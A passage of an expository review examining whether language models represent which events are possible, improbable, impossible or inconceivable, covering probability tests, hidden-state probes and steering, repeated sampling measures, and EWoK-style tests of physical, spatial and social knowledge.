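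Size made no consistent difference among the other models. The three smallest BLOOM models did better than the two larger ones, and the original Gemma models did much better than Gemma 2, but Qwen2.5 scored about the same with half a billion parameters (38.1%) as with 14 billion (38.7%). Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the problem may get worse as models train on more data. That is a long extrapolation, because Pythia trained on fewer than 300 billion tokens and the largest model in the study is much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

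### When probabilities do separate the categories

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result with different sentences. They gave every item an ending from each of the four categories, as with the chilled drink. As a baseline, they added ungrammatical endings, which they expected to have low probabilities. The models' probabilities put the categories in the expected order, from probable down to inconceivable.

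Differences between the two studies' sentences can reconcile the results. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately used impossible words that suit the context and possible words that do not. *Shades of Zero* does not do this. Lepori and colleagues also describe its items as occurring about equally often in text across the four categories, so frequency is of little help in telling the categories apart. Its violations are also of different kinds from brakes issuing tickets. Somebody bakes a cake inside a freezer, which breaks physical law, or inside a sigh, which is not a physical object.

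The contrast is less sharp than it may seem, since freezers and baking both belong in kitchens. But ordering whole categories is also easier than preferring the right sentence in each pair, because the probable sentences can score higher than the impossible ones overall even when the model ranks many individual pairs wrongly.

Jones and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence about physical impossibility from stories like the one about Marissa's improvised pillow. The psychologists who wrote the stories had balanced how closely the possible and impossible words related to the context. On average, GPT-3 gave possible versions, such as a sweater full of leaves, a higher probability than impossible ones, such as a sweater full of water. The older BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently. Jones and colleagues reported no accuracy for individual stories, so GPT-3 may still have failed on many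 of them.

*Shades of Zero* also gives a reason to think that ignorance is not the main cause of the parking ticket failure. As one model trained, its probabilities first separated inconceivable events from the rest, and separated improbable from impossible events last. In the same classification, a brake issuing a ticket is inconceivable, so models should find it easier to reject than most other events. They still fail when the word "brake" fits the context, which suggests that the context causes the failure. This argument is tentative, because the early success was with sighs and other things that are not physical objects, and models might learn the rules about living beings at a different rate.

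### From a ranking of words to a claim about knowledge

The failures that Michaelov and colleagues found are strong evidence that models rely on typicality and relatedness, at least for base models and animacy violations. They are weaker evidence about what the models know, because a word's probability depends on many things besides whether the event is possible.

Even when a context suggests that something unusual will happen, each particular unusual event can remain improbable. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested nine Llama and Qwen models on sentences in which Mary digs a hole with a shovel or a fork. Describing Mary as a surprising person beforehand made "fork" more likely, but all nine models still gave "shovel" a higher probability. People who read such passages, by contrast, tend to find "fork" easier to process than "shovel" by the end of the sentence.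 Liu and colleagues explain that Mary could dig with many odd things, so the surprising context spreads probability over many words and none of them becomes more likely than "shovel".

The guest who discovers a cure has the same disadvantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns a total probability of 50% to 1,000 unusual people, divided equally, and 0.1% to "medication". Each person gets 0.05%, half as much as "medication", even though people as a group get 500 times as much. A test that compares "guest" with "medication" would count this as a failure. Even 0.1% would be oddly high for a model that has learned that medication cannot discover anything, but the ranking alone exaggerates the error.

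Comparing whole groups of words reduces this problem. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) gave four models pairs of sentence beginnings, such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". They then compared the average log-probability of about 400 to 450 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things. A model passed a pair if the average for people was higher after "inspected" and lower after "flooded". The models passed 45–50% of pairs, where chance would give 25%. GPT-2, from 2019, did as well as the newer models, although none of the newer models had more than 4 billion parameters.

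The weakness therefore extends beyond a few unluckily chosen words. But not every failure in this test is a mistake, because many verbs that suit a thing also suit a person. For example, "The victim was blinded by the" could continue with "light" or "attacker". The average also weights rare and common nouns equally, so it doesn't measure the total probability that the model gives to people.

Sentence probabilities are even less informative when the sentences are not matched. Lepori and colleagues used sentence probabilities from Gemma 2 9B to predict how many people would call an event possible. For staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, the predictions were 59%, 63% and 60%, while the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Lepori and colleagues picked out these examples, but none contains a misleading related word, so relatedness cannot be the only reason that sentence probability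 fails to track possibility.

In *Shades of Zero*, people rated impossible and inconceivable events almost equally, with both close to zero likelihood, but models gave inconceivable events clearly lower probabilities. This difference can hardly reflect how often the events happen, since neither kind occurs. It may reflect what people write, because stories often include magic but rarely include inconceivable events such as chilling a drink with yesterday. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that models also gave lower probabilities to nonsensical phrases, such as "a glass of cold laptops", than to phrases with reversed word order, although the study treats reversed word order as the more serious violation.

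Another possible objection, that "the brake" could begin a sensible phrase such as "the brake inspector", is weak for the English items. Michaelov and colleagues put a full stop after the last word and count its probability towards the score, so predicting "inspector" there would lower the score. The English sentences were also written to avoid sensible figurative readings, and people rated the impossible versions as clearly less plausible than the possible ones.

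The more serious gap is that nobody asked these models, separately from the misleading sentence, whether medication can discover a cure. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately left such questions out because they were studying how knowledge affects prediction, not how well models answer questions. Their comparison of the guest with the stamp is a partial substitute. Lepori and colleagues add that patterns inside the models separate the categories more reliably than sentence probabilities do, which also suggests that those probabilities understate what the models have stored.

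### Graded plausibility in newer models

The newest models in Michaelov and colleagues' study date from 2024, and chat assistants have gone through further training that changes both their probabilities and their answers. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems by asking them for judgements. Each set of four sentences describes the same scene with a different person in it. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

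Eight student researchers sorted 120 such sentences into the four grades, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.1's agreement with people averaged 0.530, and people's agreement with each other averaged 0.529. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the study's standard for replacing a human judge, but the other four models did not.

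The somewhat implausible sentences were the hardest, and the best model graded only 57% of them correctly. People also disagreed most about these sentences, so many of them may have no clear right answer. This is a simpler explanation than relatedness misleading the models here too, although a hockey player, as an athlete, has more to do with a soccer field than a ballerina does. The instructions also told the models to recognise this grade by checking whether the person's occupation, usual setting, tools and actions overlapped with those of the clearly plausible person.

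*STRIVE* is therefore good evidence that some recent models, given instructions and time to reason, can rate how unlikely events are about as well as people can. It does not weaken the result with the guest and the medication, because the two tests differ in two ways. Any of the four people in the *STRIVE* scene could catch the ball, even the ballerina, so none of the events is impossible. The *STRIVE* models also reasoned before they judged, while the base models in the earlier test only predicted the next word.

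## Knowledge inside the model that the output does not follow

Researchers can examine the probability a language model assigns to a sentence and also the internal states that produce it. Lepori and colleagues examined these states for the four categories of event, from probable to inconceivable. If the states separate possible from impossible events where the model's probabilities do not, some of its failures come from how it uses its knowledge.

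### Hidden states and directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. A token's list after each layer is its hidden state at that layer. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 34 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. Every revision can draw on earlier tokens, so the hidden state of the full stop at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the hidden state after the last layer.

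A single number in the hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, but a pattern across many numbers may. Researchers describe such a pattern as a direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. They multiply each number in the state by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. The sum, called a projection, measures how strongly the state shows the pattern. For example, the state (3, 1) projected on the direction (2, 1) gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, while the state (1, 2) gives 4.

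*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes two uses for directions in a model's hidden states. A linear probe, a simple classifier, reads information from a hidden state along a direction. Steering adds the direction to the hidden state while the model runs, to see whether the output changes.

### Modal difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues built their directions from the matched sentences of *Shades of Zero*. They had a model read, for instance, that someone chilled a drink using ice and that someone chilled a drink using fire. They then subtracted the hidden state of the full stop in the second sentence from that in the first. One such difference also reflects everything else that distinguishes ice from fire. Averaging over many pairs should cancel these accidents and leave what the pairs have in common:

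v = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

Here rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are the hidden states for the more and less plausible sentences of pair i, and N is the number of pairs. The result is a modal difference vector ("modal" refers to possibility). To classify a new pair, Lepori and colleagues projected the hidden states of both sentences onto the vector and counted the sentence with the larger projection as more plausible. They made a separate vector for each pair of categories and used whichever layer worked best on *Shades of Zero* sentences held back from the averaging.

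The study covered 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. Three further sets of sentences tested whether the vectors worked on events of a different kind:

| Source of sentences | Example of an implausible event | Difference from *Shades of Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| Goulding and colleagues | Someone is about to be born with 2 wings | Can break biological rather than physical law |
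| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues | The research was funded by the microscope | Puts a thing in a person's role |
| Kauf and colleagues | The laptop bought the teacher | Puts a thing in a person's role, using the same words as the plausible version |

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability at distinguishing every pair of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. They also did better than random directions. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that they were roughly 85% accurate even at distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones.

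The last two sets include adversarial pairs, in which word associations are useless or favour the wrong sentence. The vectors classified both kinds of pair reliably. Sentence probability worked for the pairs with reordered words, but it systematically favoured the wrong sentence when that sentence contained a related word, as with a microscope rather than a traveller funding research. This agrees with the below-chance results of Michaelov and colleagues on the same English material. Lepori and colleagues give their results for these pairs in a bar chart, without exact figures.

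Another baseline that did well on the microscope pairs used principal components, the directions along which a model's hidden states vary most when it reads ordinary text. The possible sentence in these pairs ends in a person and the impossible one in a thing, so a direction that only distinguished people from things would be enough. But such a direction would pick the wrong sentence in the reordered pairs, where the possible sentence ends in "laptop" and the impossible one in "teacher". Principal components failed to classify the reordered pairs reliably. The modal difference vectors succeeded on both kinds of pair, which makes it unlikely that they only detect people. It does not rule this out, because the two kinds of pair involve different categories and therefore different vectors.

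### Size and the order of the distinctions

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors were much worse at classifying new sentences, and sentence probability was sometimes better. Size may not be the only reason, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which is older than the others and was trained on different text.

The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order. The vectors first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found this order when they compared models of increasing size, successive layers, and successive training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

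*Shades of Zero* had found a similar order in sentence probabilities during training, but those probabilities did not change substantially with model size. The hidden states did improve with size. Larger models therefore seem to hold more information about possibility without ranking sentences much better, as we would expect if they fail because they rely on surface plausibility rather than because they lack knowledge.

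### Agreement with people's judgements

Ranking two sentences is easier than judging one. To test single sentences, Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence on three vectors and fitted a statistical model that predicted, from those three numbers, what share of people would put the event in each category. They made each prediction from a fit that left out the sentence in question. A second version used only the sentence's log-probability. Some results for Gemma 2 9B show the share of people expected to call an event possible:

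| Someone is about to… | People | Vectors | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

For the earlier examples of staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, the vectors gave 94%, 67% and 25%, which were much closer to people's answers than sentence probability was. The vectors also fit people's answers best across whole datasets. When people disagreed about a sentence, as they might about whether someone could clean a floor with a hat, the vectors tended to place it between categories.

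The comparison favours the vectors because they supply three numbers and sentence probability supplies only one. That can't be the main reason for their success, since random directions and principal components also supplied three numbers and did worse. A larger concern is that some of the vectors' success comes from fitting them to people's answers. For example, researchers obtained the 9% chance of cleaning a cloud by calibrating Gemma's hidden states against human judgements, not from Gemma's output.

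### From a readable direction to hidden knowledge

These results suggest an argument that the model has knowledge it does not express:

1. A direction in the model's hidden states separates possible events from impossible ones, even when a related word makes the impossible event sound likely.
2. The direction could not do this unless the model had the relevant world knowledge.
3. The model's probabilities favour the impossible event.
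4. Therefore, the model has knowledge that its probabilities do not follow.

The second premise is open to doubt because the direction may track something that merely accompanies possibility. To check this, Lepori and colleagues compared projections with people's ratings of sentences. The probable–improbable vector mainly followed ratings of how likely an event was. The impossible–inconceivable vector followed imageability, or how easily people could picture the sentence, along with mentions of physical objects and places. The improbable–impossible vector was related to several ratings, including likelihood, imageability and even grammaticality, so it is hard to say what it represents.

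A vector that tracks likelihood would still reflect world knowledge, since knowing how likely events are is a form of it. Imageability is a more serious objection, because *Shades of Zero* makes events inconceivable with words like "sigh" and "yesterday", which are hard to picture, and a vector could track this property of the words. But imageability does not explain success on the adversarial pairs, since microscopes are as easy to picture as travellers.

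A vector that tracks possibility accurately shows that the model sorts events correctly, but not that it knows why some are impossible. Someone who knows why no one can clean a cloud could also say whether it would be possible if clouds were solid. The adversarial results concern a particularly simple kind of sorting, because a model can learn from text alone that the subject of "fund" is normally a person or an organisation. The sentences about biological law require more knowledge of the world, but they include no misleading related words. So the evidence that a model's states resist a surface cue is strongest for the distinction that is easiest to learn from word patterns.

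The model assigns a probability to "microscope" after reading "The scientific research was funded by the", but Lepori and colleagues read the hidden state at the full stop, after the model has assigned every probability that counts towards the sentence's score. Their vectors therefore show that a model can identify an event as impossible after reading about it, but not that it had done so when it predicted the word. Because the same weights produce both the prediction and the later state, a complete lack of knowledge is still a poor explanation, but the model may not apply its knowledge early enough.

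### Other ways for the knowledge to come out

The argument also compares the hidden states with only one kind of output. If the model answered correctly when asked whether anyone can clean a cloud, its knowledge would hardly be hidden. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a stricter standard. For each question, they measured knowledge as the fraction of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher:

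K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

They count knowledge as hidden only if a method that reads the hidden states gives a higher average K than every method that uses the model's output. The output methods they tried were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

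On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, a linear probe beat all three methods in each of three models. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. This is good evidence that models store some factual knowledge that their outputs don't fully reflect. But training on about 2,000 other questions had taught the probe which internal states go with correct answers, while the models had no such training in judging answers.

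The closest comparison for impossible statements comes from a small study, *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026). It asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements, such as a figure being both a perfect square and a perfect circle, as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Gemma called 58 of them paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. When its answers were scored only as coherent or incoherent, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) was 0.67. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.79 at its best layer, while classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements reached at most 0.54.

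The gap suggests that the model had information its answers did not use. But part of the gap may come from Gemma's tendency to answer "paradox", which a probe trained on the correct labels would not share. Every coherent statement was written as a control for an incoherent one, so the probe may also have detected a difference between controls and other items. Lee concludes that the study does not establish a single concept of impossibility or a causal role for the direction.

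### Steering

Models do not use every direction that a probe can read. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered a model along a direction from which a probe could predict errors in written reasoning, and the error rate changed no more than it did with random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked internal features twice, once by how much a probe relied on them and once by how much the model's output depended on them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe.

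*Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. Lepori and colleagues report some steering evidence that they call preliminary. They wrote 30 sentence beginnings and had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B complete each in five ways while adding a modal difference vector, multiplied by 5, to the hidden states. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone protected the garden with a" with fences and nets. Steering towards the improbable produced a giant inflatable, and steering towards the impossible produced a song and a cloud.

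Other completions missed the target, such as the hammer, bat and club that Llama still produced when Lepori and colleagues steered it towards inconceivable ways of hitting a ball. They also measured how unlikely the completions were under the same model without steering. Overall, in both models, unsteered completions were the most likely, followed by those steered towards the improbable, the impossible and then the inconceivable.

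A direction for possibility should produce that order, but a general disturbance could produce much of it too, because any large change to the hidden states tends to make a model's text less likely. Lepori and colleagues did not steer with random vectors of the same size, so their results do not show how much of the effect depends on possibility. If the vector for inconceivable events was longer than the others, it would also have disturbed the model more.

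The experiment did not test the failure at issue either, because it pushed models towards impossible completions of ordinary sentences. A more direct test would push a model towards possible events and check whether "traveller" becomes more likely than "microscope", without unrelated words becoming equally more likely. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports an encouraging result for judgements, as opposed to predictions. It found that steering along a plausibility direction in later layers had close to its full possible effect on the plausibility judgements of Qwen2.5 32B.

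Failing to steer a model with a modal difference vector would not show whether the model uses the information in that vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary probes rely partly on directions that have little effect on the output. When the study restricted probes to directions that do affect the output, steering improved substantially, while median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A modal difference vector could similarly mix information the model uses with information it doesn't.

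### Repeated sampling

Suppressed information might also show up if researchers ask the same question many times. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so an unlikely right answer should appear occasionally. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that take images as well as text. It uses altered pictures from *CDH-Bench* (2026), which pairs images that contradict common sense with ordinary ones. In one picture a chair floats in mid-air, and the model must say whether it is on the floor, under the floor, floating in the air or on the table.

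Unlike in the microscope sentences, world knowledge here points to the wrong answer, because chairs normally stand on floors, even though the picture shows the right one. The experiment therefore tests whether an expectation overrides what the prompt shows, and provides little evidence about whether models lack world knowledge.

Ling and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from three models and calculated two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Prior-lock@k is the probability that all k are the commonsense answer. If p of the n sampled answers to a question are the commonsense one, then:

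prior-lock@k = C(p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the final figure is an average over questions. As k went from 1 to 8, pass@k rose by 15–22 percentage points and prior-lock@k fell by 14–18. Ling and colleagues infer that the models had access to the correct visual evidence but that language priors, the expectations they had learned from text, suppressed it.

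Guessing also raises pass@k. If each answer has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a model that solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts on a mathematics test with only 30 possible answers.

A model that guesses evenly among four options is right 25% of the time on one attempt and at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time, a gain of 65 points. If it guessed this way on only 23–34% of questions and gave the same answer every time to the rest, its overall gain would be 15–22 points, which is the whole gain Ling and colleagues observed.

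Even guessing on that many questions would lower prior-lock@k by only about 6–8 points, so it does not explain both results. Biased guessing can. Suppose a model gets no useful information from the picture on 30% of questions. On those questions it picks the commonsense option 55% of the time and each of the other three 15% of the time. The changes from one attempt to eight would be:

Rise in pass@k = 0.30 × [(1 − 0.85⁸) − 0.15] ≈ 17 points

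Fall in prior-lock@k = 0.30 × (0.55 − 0.55⁸) ≈ 16 points

Both fall within the observed ranges, although this imaginary model has no suppressed evidence. The two measures therefore cannot distinguish suppressed evidence from biased guessing. Comparing how often a model chooses the right option and each of the two wrong options that common sense does not favour would help. A guesser would choose all three about equally often, whereas a model with some access to the evidence should favour the right one. Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the answers are right. A model guessing evenly among four options would get five or more of eight answers right less than 3% of the time.

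A model can guess the right answer when there are only a few options, so a right answer there is weak evidence that it has the information. On questions where a guess is very unlikely to be right, sampling can instead miss information the model has. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of their questions, and for 9% of the questions the model never produced the right answer, although the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The absence of a right answer from many samples is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

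### Asking for a description, and training on text alone

Ling and colleagues also examined the errors of one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, when it always chose its most likely next token. It got 132 of 285 questions wrong, choosing the commonsense option in 109 of them. This shows a strong bias toward that option, but not that the model had seen what was in the picture. When they repeated the failed questions with an instruction to describe the relevant detail first, the model corrected 35 of the 132. Random guessing would have corrected about 33. They did not repeat the questions the model had answered correctly, so the instruction might also turn some right answers into wrong ones.

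The descriptions are unreliable evidence. In about seven of every eight attempts at the floating chair, the model said the chair was on the floor, and one of those responses described it as resting on its legs. If a model can generate a false description to fit a wrong answer, it may also generate an accurate description to fit a right answer it has already selected.

A training experiment in the same study provides better evidence. Ling and colleagues trained the language part of Qwen3-VL 8B on written descriptions of scenes that contradict common sense. They used no images and left the part that processes images unchanged. Average accuracy on three tests with unusual images rose from 66.8% to 80.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images from two of these tests changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the model had not simply learned to pick the stranger option.

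One of those tests, VLind-Bench, is a two-choice test, so the earlier formula applies. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 86.1% on unusual images and from 91.6% to 91.9% on ordinary ones, which raises k from 0.67 to 0.78. The model could not have learned what was in the test pictures from text alone, so on many of the questions it newly got right, the visual information must already have been reaching the language part, which had been answering from expectation.

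## Physical and social knowledge tested with paired contexts

Language models that rate a microscope as more likely than a traveller to fund research often seem to have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for failures on facts about space and physical objects, because people learn these facts by moving around and handling things and seldom write them down. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* tests physical, spatial and social knowledge, and language models did worst on the physical and spatial facts.

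### Two contexts and two targets

One item has two contexts that differ by a single word:

- The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.

It also has two targets, "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali." Someone who faces a piano and turns left ends up with the piano on their right, so each target fits only one of the contexts.

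A simpler test might use only the left turn and check which target the model assigns a higher probability. A model could pass just because sentences like "The piano is right of Ali" are more common in its training text, regardless of which way Ali turns. Adding the right turn removes this advantage, because the more common sentence is wrong for one of the two turns.

The test compares the probability of each target after one context with its probability after the other. The model earns half a mark for each target it matches to the right context. The log-probability scores below are invented, and a score closer to zero means a likelier sentence:

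| Model | Target | After "turns left" | After "turns right" | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the context | right of Ali | −9.0 | −10.0 | ½ |
| | left of Ali | −11.5 | −10.8 | ½ |
| Ignores the context | right of Ali | −9.5 | −9.5 | ¼ (tie) |
| | left of Ali | −11.0 | −11.0 | ¼ (tie) |
| Repeats the word | right of Ali | −10.2 | −9.1 | 0 |
| | left of Ali | −10.4 | −11.3 | 0 |

The model that ignores the context scores 50%, the same as guessing. The model that uses the context scores 100%, even though it prefers "right of Ali" after both turns, because the test measures only whether the turn shifts its probabilities in the right direction.

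A little algebra shows how much the design excludes. Divide a target's score into three parts:

log P(T | C) = a(T) + b(C) + g(T, C)

Here a(T) is how likely the target is in general, b(C) is how far the context raises or lowers both targets, and g(T, C) is how well this target fits this context in particular. Comparing the same target in two contexts cancels a(T). A difference in b(C) favours one context for both targets, which is right for one target and wrong for the other, so on its own it earns half marks. If T₁ fits C₁ and T₂ fits C₂, full marks require

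g(T₁, C₁) + g(T₂, C₂) > g(T₁, C₂) + g(T₂, C₁)

A common sentence therefore cannot produce a high score by itself, but an association between a word in the context and a word in the target still can, because it is part of g. In the last model in the table, "turns left" makes the wrong answer, "left of Ali", more likely because words that have just appeared in a text tend to appear again. The same kind of association could favour the right answer in another item. The design thus controls for sentence frequency much better than for semantic relatedness.

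### Results by domain

The published dataset has 4,374 items testing 192 concepts in 11 domains. The concepts include "help", "deceive", "left" and "right", and the domains include social interactions, material properties and spatial relations. The researchers compared 20 open-weight models, which had between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters, with 12,480 measurements from people.

Every model did worse than people, and the results differed greatly between domains. Models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. Prompting cannot explain the whole gap, because the models also did worse than people when scored by log-probability.

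The number of items makes the results look more precise than they are. The items come from templates in which the people, objects and places can vary, and an average domain has about 400 items but only 17 concepts, or about 23 items per concept. If the items were independent, an accuracy of 75% in such a domain would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If a model always got the items on a concept all right or all wrong, the standard error would be about 10 points. The true figure is presumably between the two, so small differences between domains mean little.

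*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), which compares small research models on several tests including *EWoK*, accounts for this kind of clustering. It estimates uncertainty by drawing groups of items at random, then drawing items within each group.

Templates also help check whether a model relies on surface features. Replacing the piano with a lamp does not change what happens when Ali turns. If a model answers correctly for the piano but wrongly for the lamp, it cannot simply lack the concept of left, because both items use that concept.

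### What writers leave out

Reporting bias, the tendency to leave out the obvious, is the most direct reason to expect gaps in physical knowledge. How often texts mention an event depends on two things:

mentions = occurrences × share of occurrences reported

Suppose one event happens a million times and writers report one occurrence in 100,000, while another happens 100 times and they report half. The common event gets 10 mentions and the rare one gets 50. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that scaling up does not overcome this reporting bias in models that take images as well as text. For text, it says that large collections of explicitly stated common sense supplied what was missing.

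The bias should affect physical facts more than social ones. Many stories are about helping or deceiving someone, and writers usually describe how the other person reacts. Few writers mention that the piano is now on Ali's right, because readers can work it out if they need to. This would produce the ranking of domains that the researchers found.

*Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* (Wang, Durrett and Erk, 2018) tested the missing-knowledge explanation by supplying the knowledge. The study collected people's judgements of 3,062 simple events, half of them plausible. For example, a man can swallow candy or a paintball but not a desk, although text hardly ever mentions swallowing a paintball or a desk. A small neural network classified 68% of the events correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, using only word vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from the contexts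 in which words occur.

Wang and colleagues then added physical facts about each noun. For size, people chose the closest of six landmarks: a watch, a book, a cat, a person, a jeep or a stadium. These landmarks give more detail than "larger" and "smaller", since a man is larger than both a cat and an ant but can hug only the cat. Other scales covered weight, rigidity, sentience and whether something is solid, liquid or gas. With these facts, accuracy rose to 76%. Size and weight accounted for 60% of the errors that the added facts corrected.

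The researchers changed only the information available to the classifier, so the gain is good evidence that it had lacked that information. Many of the remaining errors also involved missing facts, such as that eggs are edible and cups are not, or that a purse is hollow and can hold scissors. Wang and colleagues added a large amount of text to help the network learn what is edible, but this was a poor remedy because the network then gave more weight to which events are typical and began to misclassify others.

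The result does not necessarily apply to large language models. The network learned from a few thousand labelled events and fixed word vectors, while a language model is trained on far more text and can combine indirect evidence. Reporting bias therefore makes physical facts harder to learn from text, but not impossible. For example, a novel that describes two people carrying a desk up the stairs gives evidence that a desk is too big to swallow, even if the fact is never stated. Text also contains spatial information. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) cites early research that found geographic structure in patterns of word co-occurrence, and more recent work in which language models inferred the layout of mazes from written descriptions.

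### Knowing "left" and working out a turn

A model can know what "left" means and still fail the piano item. It also has to represent Ali as facing the piano, turn Ali but not the piano, and work out where the piano is from Ali's new viewpoint. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and guesses between the two options whenever a step fails. It would score 95% on items with one step and 86% on items with three. Domains that need more steps would have lower scores even if the model knew the facts in every domain equally well.

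In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 100 simulated houses and tested 13 models on them in eight languages. They wanted to separate remembering a layout from transforming it. The easiest questions asked for single facts about objects. Harder ones required the model to change viewpoint, update the scene after somebody moved something, or write out a map of which objects were in or on which others.

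In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on single facts and 23% on changes of viewpoint. In any language where a model scored above 40% on single facts, it scored less than half as high on changes of viewpoint. Scores partly recovered on tasks that involved moving objects and drawing up maps, although the researchers had expected these to be harder. The main obstacle is therefore working out how a scene looks from another position, which the piano item requires, rather than keeping track of a scene in general.

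Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 percentage points. The instruction does not explain how left and right change when somebody turns, so the model must already have had much of the relevant knowledge. The same instruction lowered the score of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B by 16 points. This drop could mean either that the smaller model lacks the knowledge or that it makes more mistakes when it writes more steps.

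Pan and colleagues also gave the text-only tasks to native speakers of all eight languages. The speakers scored 0% on viewpoint in every language and about 41% on updating the scene. The researchers conclude that the tasks are difficult because a purely written description taxes working memory, and that this difficulty is not peculiar to language models. People know left from right, so a low score on these tasks does not by itself show that a model lacks that knowledge.

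However, a score of exactly zero in eight languages is strange, because some of the viewpoint questions in the full test have yes-or-no answers, and guessing should get a few of those right. The pilot may have used hard questions or strict scoring, in which case the zero would be more a result of the test than of the limits of human memory. The pilot result also can't explain the failures on the piano item, which is much shorter than a description of a house, and people did better than every model on *EWoK* as a whole.

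*SpatialText* (2026) found a similar division in another text-only test. Models were good at extracting stated properties, such as an object's colour, but most models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had trouble with mental rotation and with rebuilding a scene from a person's viewpoint. On questions about physical constraints, such as whether one object supports or hides another, Qwen-Flash scored 79% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 74%. Physical knowledge seems less of a problem for these two models than the earlier test's low scores on physical relations suggest, although the two tests use different questions.

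The study attributes Qwen-Flash's lead to greater exposure to physically grounded data. It attributes the 37% scored by DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, to overly formal reasoning interfering with physical intuition. The scores don't establish either explanation, because the models differ in size and training as well as in how they reason, and a weaker model would also do worse if it knew less.

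### Word associations in social items

The high social scores may overstate social knowledge. In an invented example, Maya either helps or hinders Tom, who is then either grateful or annoyed. "Help" often occurs near "grateful", and "hinder" near "annoyed", so a model with only these associations would match both targets to the right contexts and get full marks. The model might still favor "grateful" if Tom had helped Maya, although Tom would then have no reason to be grateful.

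Word associations are less useful in the piano item and may favour the wrong answer. This difference alone could produce a large accuracy gap between domains. By the earlier formula for two-choice tests, a model that uses knowledge for 60% of its comparisons and follows word associations in 80% of the rest would score 92% where the associations favour the right answer and 68% where they favour the wrong one. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model had far more knowledge of people than of space, when it had the same amount of both.

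Researchers can estimate the size of this effect with a bag-of-words baseline, which considers the words in a text but not their order. It would match each target to the context with the more closely related words. Where the baseline does well, a language model's success is weak evidence of knowledge. Swapping the roles, as in the earlier pairs with two people, is a stronger test. A model with knowledge of what helping is should predict that Tom will be grateful after "Maya helped Tom" but not after "Tom helped Maya".

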